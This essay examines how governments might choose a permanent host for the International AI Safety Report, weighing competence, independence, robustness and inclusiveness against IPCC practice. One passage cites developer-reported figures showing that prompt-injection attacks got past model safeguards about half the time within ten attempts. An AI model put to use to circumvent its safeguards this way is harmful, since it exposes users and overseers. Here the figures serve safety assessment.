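# Choosing a host organisation for an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI

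## The report, its host and the four criteria

An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts from many countries collect and weigh the existing research on a question and tell governments where the findings agree, where they conflict and where research is lacking. The experts run no new studies for it. They usually don't recommend policies either, so that governments with opposed interests can all use the same text. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent IPCC assessment and drew on 14,000 papers.

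The International AI Safety Report is a series, begun in 2024, about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, chairs it. Its secretariat, the staff who manage the daily work, is based mostly at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025). The government has promised to keep it there only until countries agree on a permanent host. Several organisations could plausibly take on the role, but countries have no settled method for choosing one.

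### From early proposals to Bletchley Park

The idea of a shared body of evidence on AI is older than the report. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, trace it to the Global Partnership on AI of 2018, a group of twenty-eight countries and the European Union (EU) that researched a range of AI issues. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 turned attention to the most advanced systems.

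In 2023 Ho and colleagues, a group from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that included Bengio, proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI". They took the IPCC and the equivalent bodies for biodiversity and the ozone layer as models. In support, they argued that experts disagreed widely about AI's risks, that the disagreement might get worse, and that governments would have to prepare for some dangers before they appeared.

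Ho and colleagues were fairly doubtful that the commission would work. Little research on the risks of advanced AI existed for it to summarise, so it might have to organise conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more. They also worried about politics. Climate science is a mature discipline, which protects IPCC authors from the governments that nominate them, but AI risk had no such protection. Broad representation might therefore make it harder to reach meaningful consensus. They judged the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but added that the pace of change might call for something with less institutional structure and less political authority.

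The arrangement governments made that November was closer to the lighter option. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK commissioned a "state of the science" report with the support of twenty-eight countries and the EU. Peter Kyle, then the UK's science secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the UK had commissioned the report as host of the summit and supplied operational support through the secretariat (Kyle, 2025). An interim version appeared in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, the first full report in January 2025 for one in Paris, and the second in February 2026 for one in India.

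### Who does what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short rulebook from February 2024, established the division of work. The chair is responsible for the whole report, makes the final decisions on its scope and text, and appoints its writers and a group of senior advisers. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The secretariat handles administration and is accountable for quality and punctuality.

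The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 senior advisers and a writing team of more than 30 people under two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Its advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Panel members are also expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel.

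The secretariat of that edition has fourteen named staff. Nine work at AISI and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio, the report's chair, was scientific director for years. Calling the UK the host is therefore a slight simplification, and a change of host need not move all fourteen jobs.

### What a host does over one cycle

The second edition took about a year, from the Paris summit in February 2025 to publication in February 2026.

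The first criterion is money. The UK's science department provided the operational support for the first report. The 2024 rulebook contains no budget and does not say who should pay after the first year. This mattered little while one government was willing to support the work, but a new host would need to know who would pay before it hired anyone.

The secretariat also recruits writers and advises the chair on whom to pick. Two people advised the chair while the second edition was being planned, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants to the report team. Someone has to draw up the terms for changes like that. The secretariat also assembles the advisory panel, which means asking several dozen governments for nominations and waiting for their replies. In July 2025, as the planning phase was ending, the UK government still listed Australia as "Awaiting nomination".

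The writers then gather the evidence. In climate science this would largely mean reading journals, but much of the important work on advanced AI never goes through peer review, and the UK government accepted from the start that some sources would not be peer-reviewed. The rulebook calls for high-quality sources, acknowledgement of their limits, and openness about contributors' interests. With unreviewed sources, the report's own people have to do more of the checking that journal referees would otherwise do. The second edition also went slightly beyond pure synthesis, as Bengio and colleagues drew on new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to present specific scenarios and forecasts.

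The secretariat is probably most useful during review. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. For the second edition, these reviewers included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and about 30 civil society organisations. The secretariat convenes the panel, which should meet at least twice per report, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. A near-final draft goes back to the panel, and members who still disagree may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. All these steps must finish before a summit whose date the host does not control.

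Publishing the report involves checking the citations and copyediting a text that ran to 220 pages in 2026. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page also offered the first report's executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official languages of the United Nations (UN) other than English. The Crown owns the copyright in both editions, but the second edition's open licence lets others reuse the text, so copyright should not be much of an obstacle to a successor.

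Work on the report now continues between editions. In October 2025 the team published an interim update because the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", as its authors explained in an article quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A second update followed in November, and the *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) credits staff at the same two institutions, AISI and Mila. To match the present secretariat's output, a prospective host would therefore need to budget for more than one report a year.

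The last task has not come up yet, because Bengio has chaired every edition. The 2024 rulebook has no procedure for replacing him. The UK government appointed him, and in January 2025 it announced that he would stay for that year. If that practice carries over, the next host will have a large say in who becomes chair, and the chair decides what the report finally contains.

### A promise without a date

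The rulebook required the secretariat to explore options for reports beyond 2024, with the aim of announcing a plan before the first full report came out. When that report was published on 29 January 2025, there was still no long-term plan. The UK government stated in its press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, that it had agreed with participating countries to go on providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and that Bengio would continue as chair for 2025. It also said that discussions under the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the international network of government AI safety institutes, along with consultations with stakeholders, would inform the choice of home.

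The undertaking protects the report against a gap between hosts, but it sets no deadline. It also doesn't specify which countries must agree, by what procedure, or what would make a home "suitable". A host government could keep the secretariat indefinitely without breaking the undertaking, and would have no agreed way to hand it over if it wanted to.

The second edition, in February 2026, came from the same secretariat, and Bengio still chaired it, although the announcement had covered only 2025. Bengio, the British AI minister and the Indian technology minister each wrote a foreword, but none of the forewords mentions a third edition or a new host. Bengio writes in his that the report now concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

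The circumstances of both the host and the chair have since changed. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's incoming government disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which AISI belonged. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The change has evidently gone ahead, since the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair that September in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The second edition still gives an email address at the disbanded department.

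Bengio, meanwhile, has become co-chair of the UN panel alongside the journalist Maria Ressa (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Neither development cancels the undertaking of January 2025. But the report's chair now has a second, partly overlapping assessment to lead, and whoever plans a third edition of the report will have to consider whether one person can lead both.

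### Where the four criteria come from

The fullest public attempt to describe a good permanent host is a paper by Pouget and colleagues, published in August 2024, before all this. It followed a July expert workshop on the future of such assessments, held by the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The workshop used the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The paper has 24 authors and includes a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

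Pouget and colleagues called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of these risks, but they criticised the arrangements around it. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK alone set the procedures. The report's writers could not use proprietary or classified data, and the mandate lasted only a year. Pouget and colleagues recommended that independent scientists continue to assess advanced AI at least once a year, separately from a broader and more political UN process. They also recommended giving the assessment a permanent host institution, a long-term commitment of resources and an enduring mandate. An international organisation would probably have to take over the UK's current role.

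The ideal host, in their view, would meet four criteria:

- Competence, "in the form of resources, connections, expertise, and experience".
- Independence, which means taking in insights from several governments and private companies "without becoming captured by any group or perspective".
- Robustness, or "operating without distortion by any political and commercial disputes" in which the host, its members or its funders are involved.
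- Global inclusiveness, "drawing participation and support from a broad and diverse group of countries", with those "most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI systems" as an absolute minimum.

Independence and robustness are easy to confuse. If a government pays for the secretariat and presses the writers to soften a chapter, that is a failure of independence, and it can happen even in calm times. If the government never comments on a draft but withdraws its money during a trade dispute with another member of the host organisation, the host is independent but not robust. Nobody has interfered with the findings, but the next edition may come out late or not at all.

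The paper sets a minimum that candidates must meet for only one criterion, global inclusiveness, and it gives no weights for trading one criterion against another. Competence also combines separate strengths, since an organisation may have a long record of publishing reports but hardly any contacts inside AI companies.

The criteria are based on expert judgement rather than an empirical test, such as comparing the hosts of past assessments to see which qualities went with reports that governments used. Pouget and colleagues discuss precedents, including the IPCC and the UN's committee on atomic radiation, but as sources of ideas for how a UN process could involve governments. They call their ratings of candidate hosts "initial indications" for more detailed analysis. An empirical test would be hard to run because there are only a handful of comparable assessments, and their subjects differ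 so much that it would be difficult to attribute a success to the host.

The earlier proposal lends some support, because the concerns Ho and colleagues raise about scientific difficulty, politicisation and representation cover much of the same ground. I would not count the two papers as separate confirmations, though, because Robert Trager, who helped to convene the 2024 workshop, is an author of both. The wider circle is also small, and two of the 2024 paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, were in the writing group for the report's second edition.

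The list also rests on a prior decision that scientists should control the report and policymakers should have limited input, such as endorsing the questions it covers. For the UN's process, Pouget and colleagues recommended nearly the opposite, with governments closely involved in the drafting, because governments are more likely to accept conclusions they helped to write. Someone who wants governments to have that role in the advanced AI report too could accept all four headings and still object to how the paper defines independence.

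## Competence: expertise, speed and access to company data

Pouget and colleagues rated two of their candidate hosts "Uncertain" on competence, for different reasons. The national AI safety institutes had technical talent and close ties to companies, but they were new, and nobody knew whether they could run a report together. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from many countries, had expert members but would need outside money and might have little bargaining power with AI companies. Because the overall rating doesn't distinguish between these problems, it is more useful for a government to check five things separately: technical staff, experience with large author teams, funding, speed, and working contacts with AI companies.

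### Staff, authors and money

Outside researchers write the report, but the secretariat still needs people who can tell, often at short notice, when a result is weaker than it looks, as well as good administrators. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* said that the best AI models could answer about 26% of Humanity's Last Exam, a test with thousands of expert-level questions, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. It also cited an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the exam's own answers to chemistry and biology questions were likely wrong. The rise in scores probably still reflects real progress, but if the estimate is right, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%.

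They treated SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with similar care. Top models solved over 60% of its problems, but one analysis had found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between the models' output and the test's problems, compared with 18% for similar tests. This suggests that the models had memorised some of the problems in training. A reader without a technical background could easily have repeated the 60% figure and missed the overlap.

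Test scores are hard to turn into estimates of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list what makes AI risks hard to estimate. Researchers design most tests to be repeatable and to compare models under controlled conditions, but estimating a risk requires evidence about attackers who adapt and about what people do with a system in messy settings. Someone has to use judgement to get from one to the other, and the workshop's participants thought that few people knew both AI and a field such as biology well enough to do so. A host can't assume that it will find these people by advertising a few posts.

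Experience with large author teams is easier to check. The interim report of May 2024 involved 75 experts, the first full report 96 and the second edition more than 100. The secretariat supported this work despite considerable turnover. Only five of the ten staff named in the first full *International AI Safety Report* were still listed a year later, both of those at Mila and three of the eight at the UK institute. The lists don't include reasons for the departures, but they suggest that much of the know-how lies in written procedures, in the writing team and at Mila. A new host could keep all three if it negotiated for them.

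The funding has to cover a full cycle, including the months of preparation before writing starts. Planning for the second edition began a year before publication. A new host would also have to negotiate terms, hire people and build its working processes, so it would probably need about eighteen months of secure funding for its first edition. An organisation that raises its income project by project could manage this only if its donors commit before the work starts. Funding is probably the easiest of the five parts of competence for outsiders to supply, because a willing government can fund a secretariat fairly quickly but can't give an organisation ten years' experience of publishing reports.

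### How long an assessment takes

The established scientific assessments work on a timescale of years. Pouget and colleagues put a full IPCC cycle at five to seven years. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, took about three years to produce its 2019 global assessment. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, requires its members to assess the science at least every four years. The dates of the AI report's two interim updates come from its PR Newswire press releases, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) and *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

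| Assessment | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, full cycle | 5–7 years | Whole process |
| IPBES global assessment, 2019 | About 3 years | Work on one report |
| Ozone assessments | Up to 4 years | Interval between assessments |
| AI interim report, May 2024 | 6 months | Commissioning to publication |
| First full AI report, January 2025 | About 15 months | Commissioning to publication, with the interim report on the way |
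| First AI update, 15 October 2025 | 8½ months | Time since the first full report |
| Second AI update, 25 November 2025 | 6 weeks | Time since the first update |
| Second AI report, February 2026 | About 12 months | Start of planning to publication |

The figures measure different things, so they support only a rough comparison. They also reflect procedure as much as skill. The IPCC's timetable includes line-by-line approval, in which delegates from 195 governments must agree on every sentence of a summary, and the AI report has no similar step. An organisation that has been slow under that kind of procedure might be quite fast without it. A new host that added government approval to the AI report could make the report much slower to produce.

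Even the present timetable has been too slow at times. Work on the text of the first full report ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out on 29 January 2025. In those eight weeks OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored well above all earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front of the report, saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since his team wrote the risk assessments.

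A more recent example comes from mathematics. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) summarises the preliminary report that the UN's scientific panel released in July 2026. According to that summary, AI performance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% to 88% in one year, an average of almost six percentage points a month. At that rate, a report published eight weeks after writing ended would be about ten points out of date on the day it appeared. A reader who consulted it just before the next annual edition would find a score less than a quarter of the current one.

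This is one test in one subject, and the panel warned that models can memorise published solutions. Mathematical capabilities also don't translate directly into risks. Other parts of the report, such as the account of how companies organise risk management, presumably become outdated more slowly. So the host needs a way to replace outdated parts, but it doesn't have to rewrite 220 pages every few months.

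Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the interim updates of October and November 2025 were meant to give policymakers timely evidence without lowering the report's standards. Narrowing the subject made this feasible. The October update covered capabilities and their implications for several risks, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management.

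The updates are short, but they still take a lot of people. The October update lists 18 writers, including the two lead writers, and the November update lists 13. The secretariat had 14 named staff for the October update and 13 for the November one, compared with 14 for the full edition that followed, though many of them were presumably working on that edition at the same time. A candidate that budgets for an update based on its length will probably run short of staff.

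It's also unclear whether the practice has become permanent. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised its page *First key update* (2025) in June 2026, and the page still mentioned only two updates since January 2025.

### Judging work that nobody has refereed

Pouget and colleagues say that AI researchers often skip peer review because they want their work to have an effect sooner. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies whose products are being assessed. According to Phillips's summary, 91% of notable AI models came from the private sector. If the report's writers excluded all work that had not been peer reviewed, they would lose much of what governments want to know.

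The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed signs of quality for choosing among such sources. They included an original contribution, a fair account of earlier research, a clear description of methods and their limits, an honest discussion of possible objections, and influence among scientists. These are sensible, but most concern how well a paper is written. A company can describe its methods clearly and still withhold the data an outsider would need to check them. Influence is also a poor guide to results that are only weeks old.

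Labelling is a second safeguard. In the October 2025 update, an asterisk marks any reference published by an AI company, and any preprint (a paper released before peer review) with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. Of the first 92 references, 21 have one. The asterisks identify unreviewed company work, but not every paper in which a company had a stake. For example, a well-known 2022 paper by OpenAI researchers on training models with human feedback has no asterisk because it appeared at a peer-reviewed conference.

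Sometimes the writers have little to rely on besides company figures. The November update, published under UK government copyright, charts how often attackers could get past a model's safeguards with prompt injection, meaning input designed to circumvent them. The success rate had fallen slightly over time but was still about half when attackers had ten attempts. The developers reported these rates themselves, and the writers disclosed this in the caption. A careful host should probably require at least that disclosure.

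Having someone independent repeat the tests would be a stronger check. A secretariat inside a technical institute can ask colleagues there to do this, while one elsewhere would need to hire a testing organisation. Such organisations are scarce. The UN panel wrote that the institutions needed for independent assessments of capabilities and risks "remain embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

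For estimates of catastrophic risk, repetition doesn't help much, because the events haven't happened and there is no record to compare the estimates with. As a partial test, Jackson and colleagues suggest changing the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion holds. Suppose an estimate of yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks rests on one expert's guess that 5% of attempts succeed. If the estimate doubles when the guess becomes 10%, the writers should report a wide range and identify the guess behind it. If the estimate barely changes, they can worry less about that input. The test shows readers where the estimate is weak, but not whether it is right.

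IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel, offers some precedent for accepting a wider range of evidence. It uses government reports, publications by non-profits, and indigenous and local knowledge when it considers them relevant and credible. According to Pouget and colleagues, this flexibility made its work somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy. A host that accepts a wider range of sources therefore needs stricter rules on how writers describe them.

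### Getting data out of companies

The report's writers can only check what companies release, and Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in what they share. Unpublished material could include test results, figures on how many people use a system and for what, and records of harm. A host with good contacts might obtain some of it.

The acknowledgements give a rough picture of the present secretariat's contacts. Fourteen companies reviewed the first full report and 18 reviewed the second. OpenAI appears only on the second list. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer on the first list, is absent from the second, and no other Chinese company replaced it. So the list grew, but its coverage of China, one of the two leading AI countries, got worse. Reviewing a draft also asks much less of a company than handing over data, because the company can do it without revealing anything new.

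Good contacts with companies may not be enough to secure access to their models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. It didn't restore public access to one of the models, Fable 5, until 1 July. During those weeks, a secretariat in London or Montreal could have been unable to try the model even if it had excellent relations with Anthropic.

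Pouget and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary, an organisation that collects confidential data from several companies and passes on only what they have agreed to release. They don't specify the details, but the basic steps are fairly clear. The intermediary and the companies first agree on what to measure and how to define it, since one company may call an "incident" what another calls a "blocked attempt". The companies then submit their figures under a contract that limits how anyone may use them. The intermediary checks for gaps and errors, removes identifying details, combines the figures and gives the result to the report's writers. It could also use the tiered disclosure that Jackson and colleagues recommend, which lets a few vetted people see more detail than the public.

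Companies would need a reason to take part. Pouget and colleagues mention reporting requirements and "safe harbor" rules, which would protect a company from penalties over information it volunteers. Only governments can provide these, so a host can't build the system alone. The evidence that companies want such a system is also thin, since the paper cites a single workshop participant who reported meaningful interest from industry.

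Anonymity is a particular problem because there are so few leading developers. The November 2025 update names three, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that had strengthened their safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that their models could help with biological weapons. Suppose these three had blocked 20, 40 and 90 serious attempts at misuse, and an intermediary published the average, 50. The company with 20 could work out that its two rivals had blocked 130 between them. If either rival had disclosed its own number, the company could work out the other's too. Publishing broad ranges or delaying publication would help, but either would make the data less useful for a report meant to be up to date.

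Aviation has a working version of this arrangement. Since 2007, US airlines have shared flight data and staff safety reports through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, removes identifying details and pools the data for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry. An airline can compare its own record with the pooled data without seeing any individual competitor's. The programme got rivals to share sensitive information, and by 2021 the participating airlines operated nearly all US commercial flights. An audit that year by the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had made progress but still had work to do on predicting, prioritising and communicating risks.

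A later accident showed how serious that kind of weakness can be. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. The FAA had access to records of these encounters but hadn't acted on them in time. Not all of the records came from the sharing programme, but the data an intermediary persuades companies to share will also do little good unless somebody has the time and skill to look for patterns in them. For the AI report, the host's technical staff or the writers would have to do this.

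### Signs that an outsider could check

Almost any candidate will describe itself as competent, so a government would do better to ask for evidence that is hard to produce on request.

| Part of competence | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Employees who have tested AI models and published the results; public corrections to the organisation's own reports | Famous names on an advisory board |
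| Large author teams | A report by dozens of authors from many countries, delivered by a deadline that someone else set | A large membership, or a record of big conferences |
| Funding | Signed commitments from the start of planning to publication, with interim updates included | A statement of support, or money for the first year only |
| Speed | The number of days between the end of writing and publication, over several reports | The number of publications a year |
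| Company contacts | A signed data agreement, or published figures that a company had not already released | A list of companies that reviewed a draft |

The present secretariat would do well on large author teams and reasonably well on speed. Its public record is weaker on funding and company data, since the published reports contain neither a budget for the full cycle nor a data agreement. A new candidate shouldn't have to beat the secretariat on every criterion, especially if the candidate keeps the writers and the Mila staff.

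A candidate with no comparable record could produce one interim update as a trial while the UK still runs the full report. The candidate would have to recruit writers, vet unreviewed sources, get comments from companies and meet a deadline, on a small scale. If the trial went badly, the full report would still have a secretariat.

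## Independence from governments and companies

A host's formal independence, which its rules guarantee, can differ from its actual independence, which depends on what happens when a powerful government or company dislikes a finding. A host with strict rules may still give way to a funder, and one with weak rules may have a funder that never takes advantage of them. A government choosing a host can read the rules to assess formal independence, but it needs a record of past disputes to judge actual independence.

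Formal rules seem to be a fairly poor guide to how independent an organisation is in practice. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall compared the performance of international organisations, partly using evaluations by donor governments. Organisations with more freedom in practice to set their own policies tended to perform better. Lall argued that founding rules can't guarantee this freedom, because governments try to use organisations for national ends whatever the rules are. It depended more on alliances with bodies other than national governments, and on how technical the work was, since governments find technical work harder to supervise.

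Lall's data don't follow organisations over time, so good performance may be partly a cause of independence, since governments have less reason to interfere with an organisation that already does well. Running a food aid programme is also quite different from writing a scientific report. Still, if Lall is right, a candidate with close ties to science academies and civil society groups may be safer than one with a stronger statute but no such ties.

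### From commission to publication

Outsiders can influence a report before it is written. At the IPCC, member governments approve an outline of chapter titles and bullet points. According to De Pryck, who studies the IPCC, this lets governments define a report's mandate, and even the terms used in an outline can cause controversy.

The AI report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides its scope. This keeps the decision away from governments, but outsiders can't see how he makes it. The second edition dropped several subjects that the first had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio wrote that the narrower scope followed "extensive consultation", but didn't name the people consulted. He had a reasonable scientific case for concentrating on risks at the frontier, and there is no sign that a company asked for the change. But AI companies have a lot of money at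 stake in copyright disputes, for example, so a host should probably publish who asked for what when the scope changes.

The IPCC chose 721 experts from 2,858 nominations as authors for its sixth assessment, according to *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026). Governments nominate candidates and a bureau of scientists selects from them, so a government can't guarantee a particular person a place, but it can leave a critic off its list. Governments don't nominate the AI report's writers, but the secretariat advises the chair, which gives some influence to whoever draws up the list of candidates.

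Funders can affect a report without making demands if staff believe that the next grant depends on how the last report was received. Pouget and colleagues gave the International Science Council their highest rating for independence, but warned that its project-by-project funding could make its work sensitive to funders.

The secretariat's staff are a less obvious channel for outside influence. They coordinate edits and, under the UK government's 2024 rules, advise the chair on "making the report suitable for a policy audience". That advice could range from shortening a sentence to softening a conclusion. Most of the current staff work for a British government institute. No evidence has emerged that they have misused the role, but a log of the changes they propose would let the chair show that they haven't.

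Companies can influence the findings without contacting the writers, by publishing some test results and withholding others. A trusted intermediary could reduce this problem, but only for data that companies agree to hand over. Companies also comment on drafts. They know their systems best, so some of their corrections will be right, and the writers have to separate these from requests for more favourable wording.

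The release date gives the host a last opportunity to interfere. The 2024 rules scheduled the first full report for the last quarter of that year, but it came out in late January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The delay probably had more to do with the summit than with the contents, but a host that controls the date could hold an unwelcome report until after a vote in parliament. Agreeing the date at the start of the cycle would make such a delay easier to spot.

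### Line-by-line approval

At the IPCC, governments also have a formal say over the text. They accept the long chapters and the technical summary as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing individual lines, but they approve the much shorter summary for policymakers sentence by sentence (IPCC, 2024). Governments concentrate their efforts on this summary because it is the only part most politicians and journalists read.

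The authors draft the summary and send it to governments, which reply with thousands of comments. The authors revise it, then meet the delegates and go through the text with them until nobody objects. The climate scientist Katharine Mach, quoted in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, said that the discussions take a week and often continue through the night in the final days. The negotiation can also affect the chapters, because even after governments have accepted them, authors may change them where this is necessary for consistency with the summary.

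Mach led the first comprehensive study of how the summaries change. *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries*, a conference abstract of the work, notes that earlier accounts had relied on anecdotes and personal perspectives. In the full study, published in *Science Advances* in 2016, Mach and three colleagues compared successive versions of recent summaries. Review and approval usually made the text longer, by between 17% and 53%, but politically sensitive passages got shorter when delegates couldn't agree on them. In the one summary the team followed through every stage, most changes came before the meeting, when the authors were answering written comments. These changes mainly improved clarity and rigour, while changes at the meeting added examples, qualifications and material of interest to policymakers.

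These results don't support the idea that governments simply cut what they dislike. But word counts can't show whether the one sentence a government really cared about stayed in the text.

Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, used published accounts of the meetings to study which countries objected to which of 574 statements in six summaries from 2013 to 2022. Hai recorded countries that asked for a change as opposing the draft wording, and countries that resisted the change as supporting the draft wording. Hai then used a statistical model to place the countries along a line according to the sides they had taken.

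Countries' positions in UN General Assembly votes explained 48% of the variation in their places on this line, and their total emissions explained 13%. Their politics should have mattered little if they had acted as neutral reviewers. The main divide was between older industrial powers such as the United States and newer ones such as India, which disagree about who should pay for cutting emissions. Some countries kept quiet because their delegations were too small to take part, and Hai can't observe their views, so the model shows what governments argued for rather than everything they wanted.

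Hai also found some evidence that large emitters with opposed politics clashed less over uncertain statements, perhaps because they could agree to stress the uncertainty and weaken the case for costly action. Hai calls this result only suggestive. If it holds, the countries with the largest AI industries might find it easier to agree on weak wording about AI than large emitters now do about climate change, because most findings about AI risk are uncertain.

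### Does approval weaken the findings?

Critics of approval can point to specific changes in wording. A draft summary that IPCC delegates negotiated in March 2023 stated that solar and wind power were now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. After strong objections from Saudi Arabia, the final version stated only that keeping high-emission systems may, in some regions and sectors, cost more than switching to low-emission ones, according to Axios reporters cited in Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*. The final wording isn't false, but it is much less useful to an energy minister.

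Fossil fuel producers also removed references to the need to phase out fossil fuels, according to Hai. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was chairing the UN climate talks, claimed there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out. A spokesperson later defended this as "quoting the science". Once governments had removed the point from the summary, one of them could treat its absence as a scientific finding.

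Attempts to remove a finding sometimes fail. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the idea of a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit while keeping warming below a given level. *Changing climate change*, a history of the concept, describes it as reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The report's authors had expected opposition because of review comments and rumours, and had prepared support for each sentence of the relevant text.

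The main argument for approval is that governments find it hard to reject a text they have agreed to. Geden (2025) writes that countries at the UN climate talks usually don't question the view of climate change they approved at the IPCC. The Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021 paraphrases several statements from an IPCC summary. Such agreement is a substantial benefit because negotiators who accept the same facts can spend their time deciding what to do about them.

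It's less clear how far the benefit extends beyond the negotiators. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* notes that governments' involvement is meant to help secure their support, but that researchers know surprisingly little about how well parliamentarians understand the summaries' key messages. Approval also commits governments to whatever text is left after the negotiation, so omissions can become as authoritative as the agreed wording.

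Both arguments are probably right, and which matters more depends on the report's purpose. Line-by-line approval makes sense for a treaty negotiation, which needs a text that nobody will reopen. But a yearly warning about new AI risks has to be clearly worded and published soon, so its host would lose more than it gained by adopting that process.

### Influence without a vote

Dropping approval wouldn't remove government influence, because governments can still comment on drafts. Crippa and Bayer analysed roughly 3,600 of the 4,954 comments that governments submitted on the draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions, excluding purely editorial comments and comments from the EU, among others. For each comment, they checked whether the IPCC authors had changed the text in response, and what share of the authors responsible worked in the country that made the comment.

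Authors were more likely to act on comments from their own country. In the model, a comment had a 43% chance of leading to a change if none of the responsible academics worked in the commenting country, and a 63% chance if about a third did. The pattern was strongest for university academics. It was weak or absent for a group that included ministry and company employees, although government employees should be the easiest for a government to pressure. Crippa and Bayer therefore think career incentives are a more likely explanation than government pressure. Academics benefit from research funding and public appointments at home, so they may accommodate their own government without anyone asking them to.

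Subject expertise is another possible explanation, and it is hard to rule out. The model adjusts for some countries writing better comments in general and for some passages attracting more changes, but it can't fully adjust for a country being especially strong in one subject. If Germany has many experts on heating buildings, for example, it may supply both more authors and better comments for a passage on that subject.

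Crippa and Bayer also ran an experiment in which 167 IPCC authors judged invented government comments, with the name of the government partly randomised. The IPCC authors showed no preference for their own government. But the sample was too small to detect a modest effect, and the participants decided alone, whereas in actual IPCC work authors decide in teams.

Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, found that governments also target their comments at passages likely to create winners and losers at home. In an AI report, those would presumably include passages on jobs, open models and the safety of a country's own companies.

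### Who controls the AI report's text

The AI report gives governments much less power than the IPCC does.

| Decision | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments approve an outline | The chair decides, with advice from the panel |
| Authors | Governments nominate and a bureau selects | The chair selects, with advice from the secretariat |
| Wording of the summary | Governments and authors agree on each sentence | The writers decide, and the chair has the final say |
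| Remaining disagreement | Delegates negotiate until nobody objects, or drop the passage | A panel member may record a different view |

Bengio and colleagues state in the second edition that the writing team, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The advisory panel provided "technical feedback only", so its members can criticise a draft but cannot veto it.

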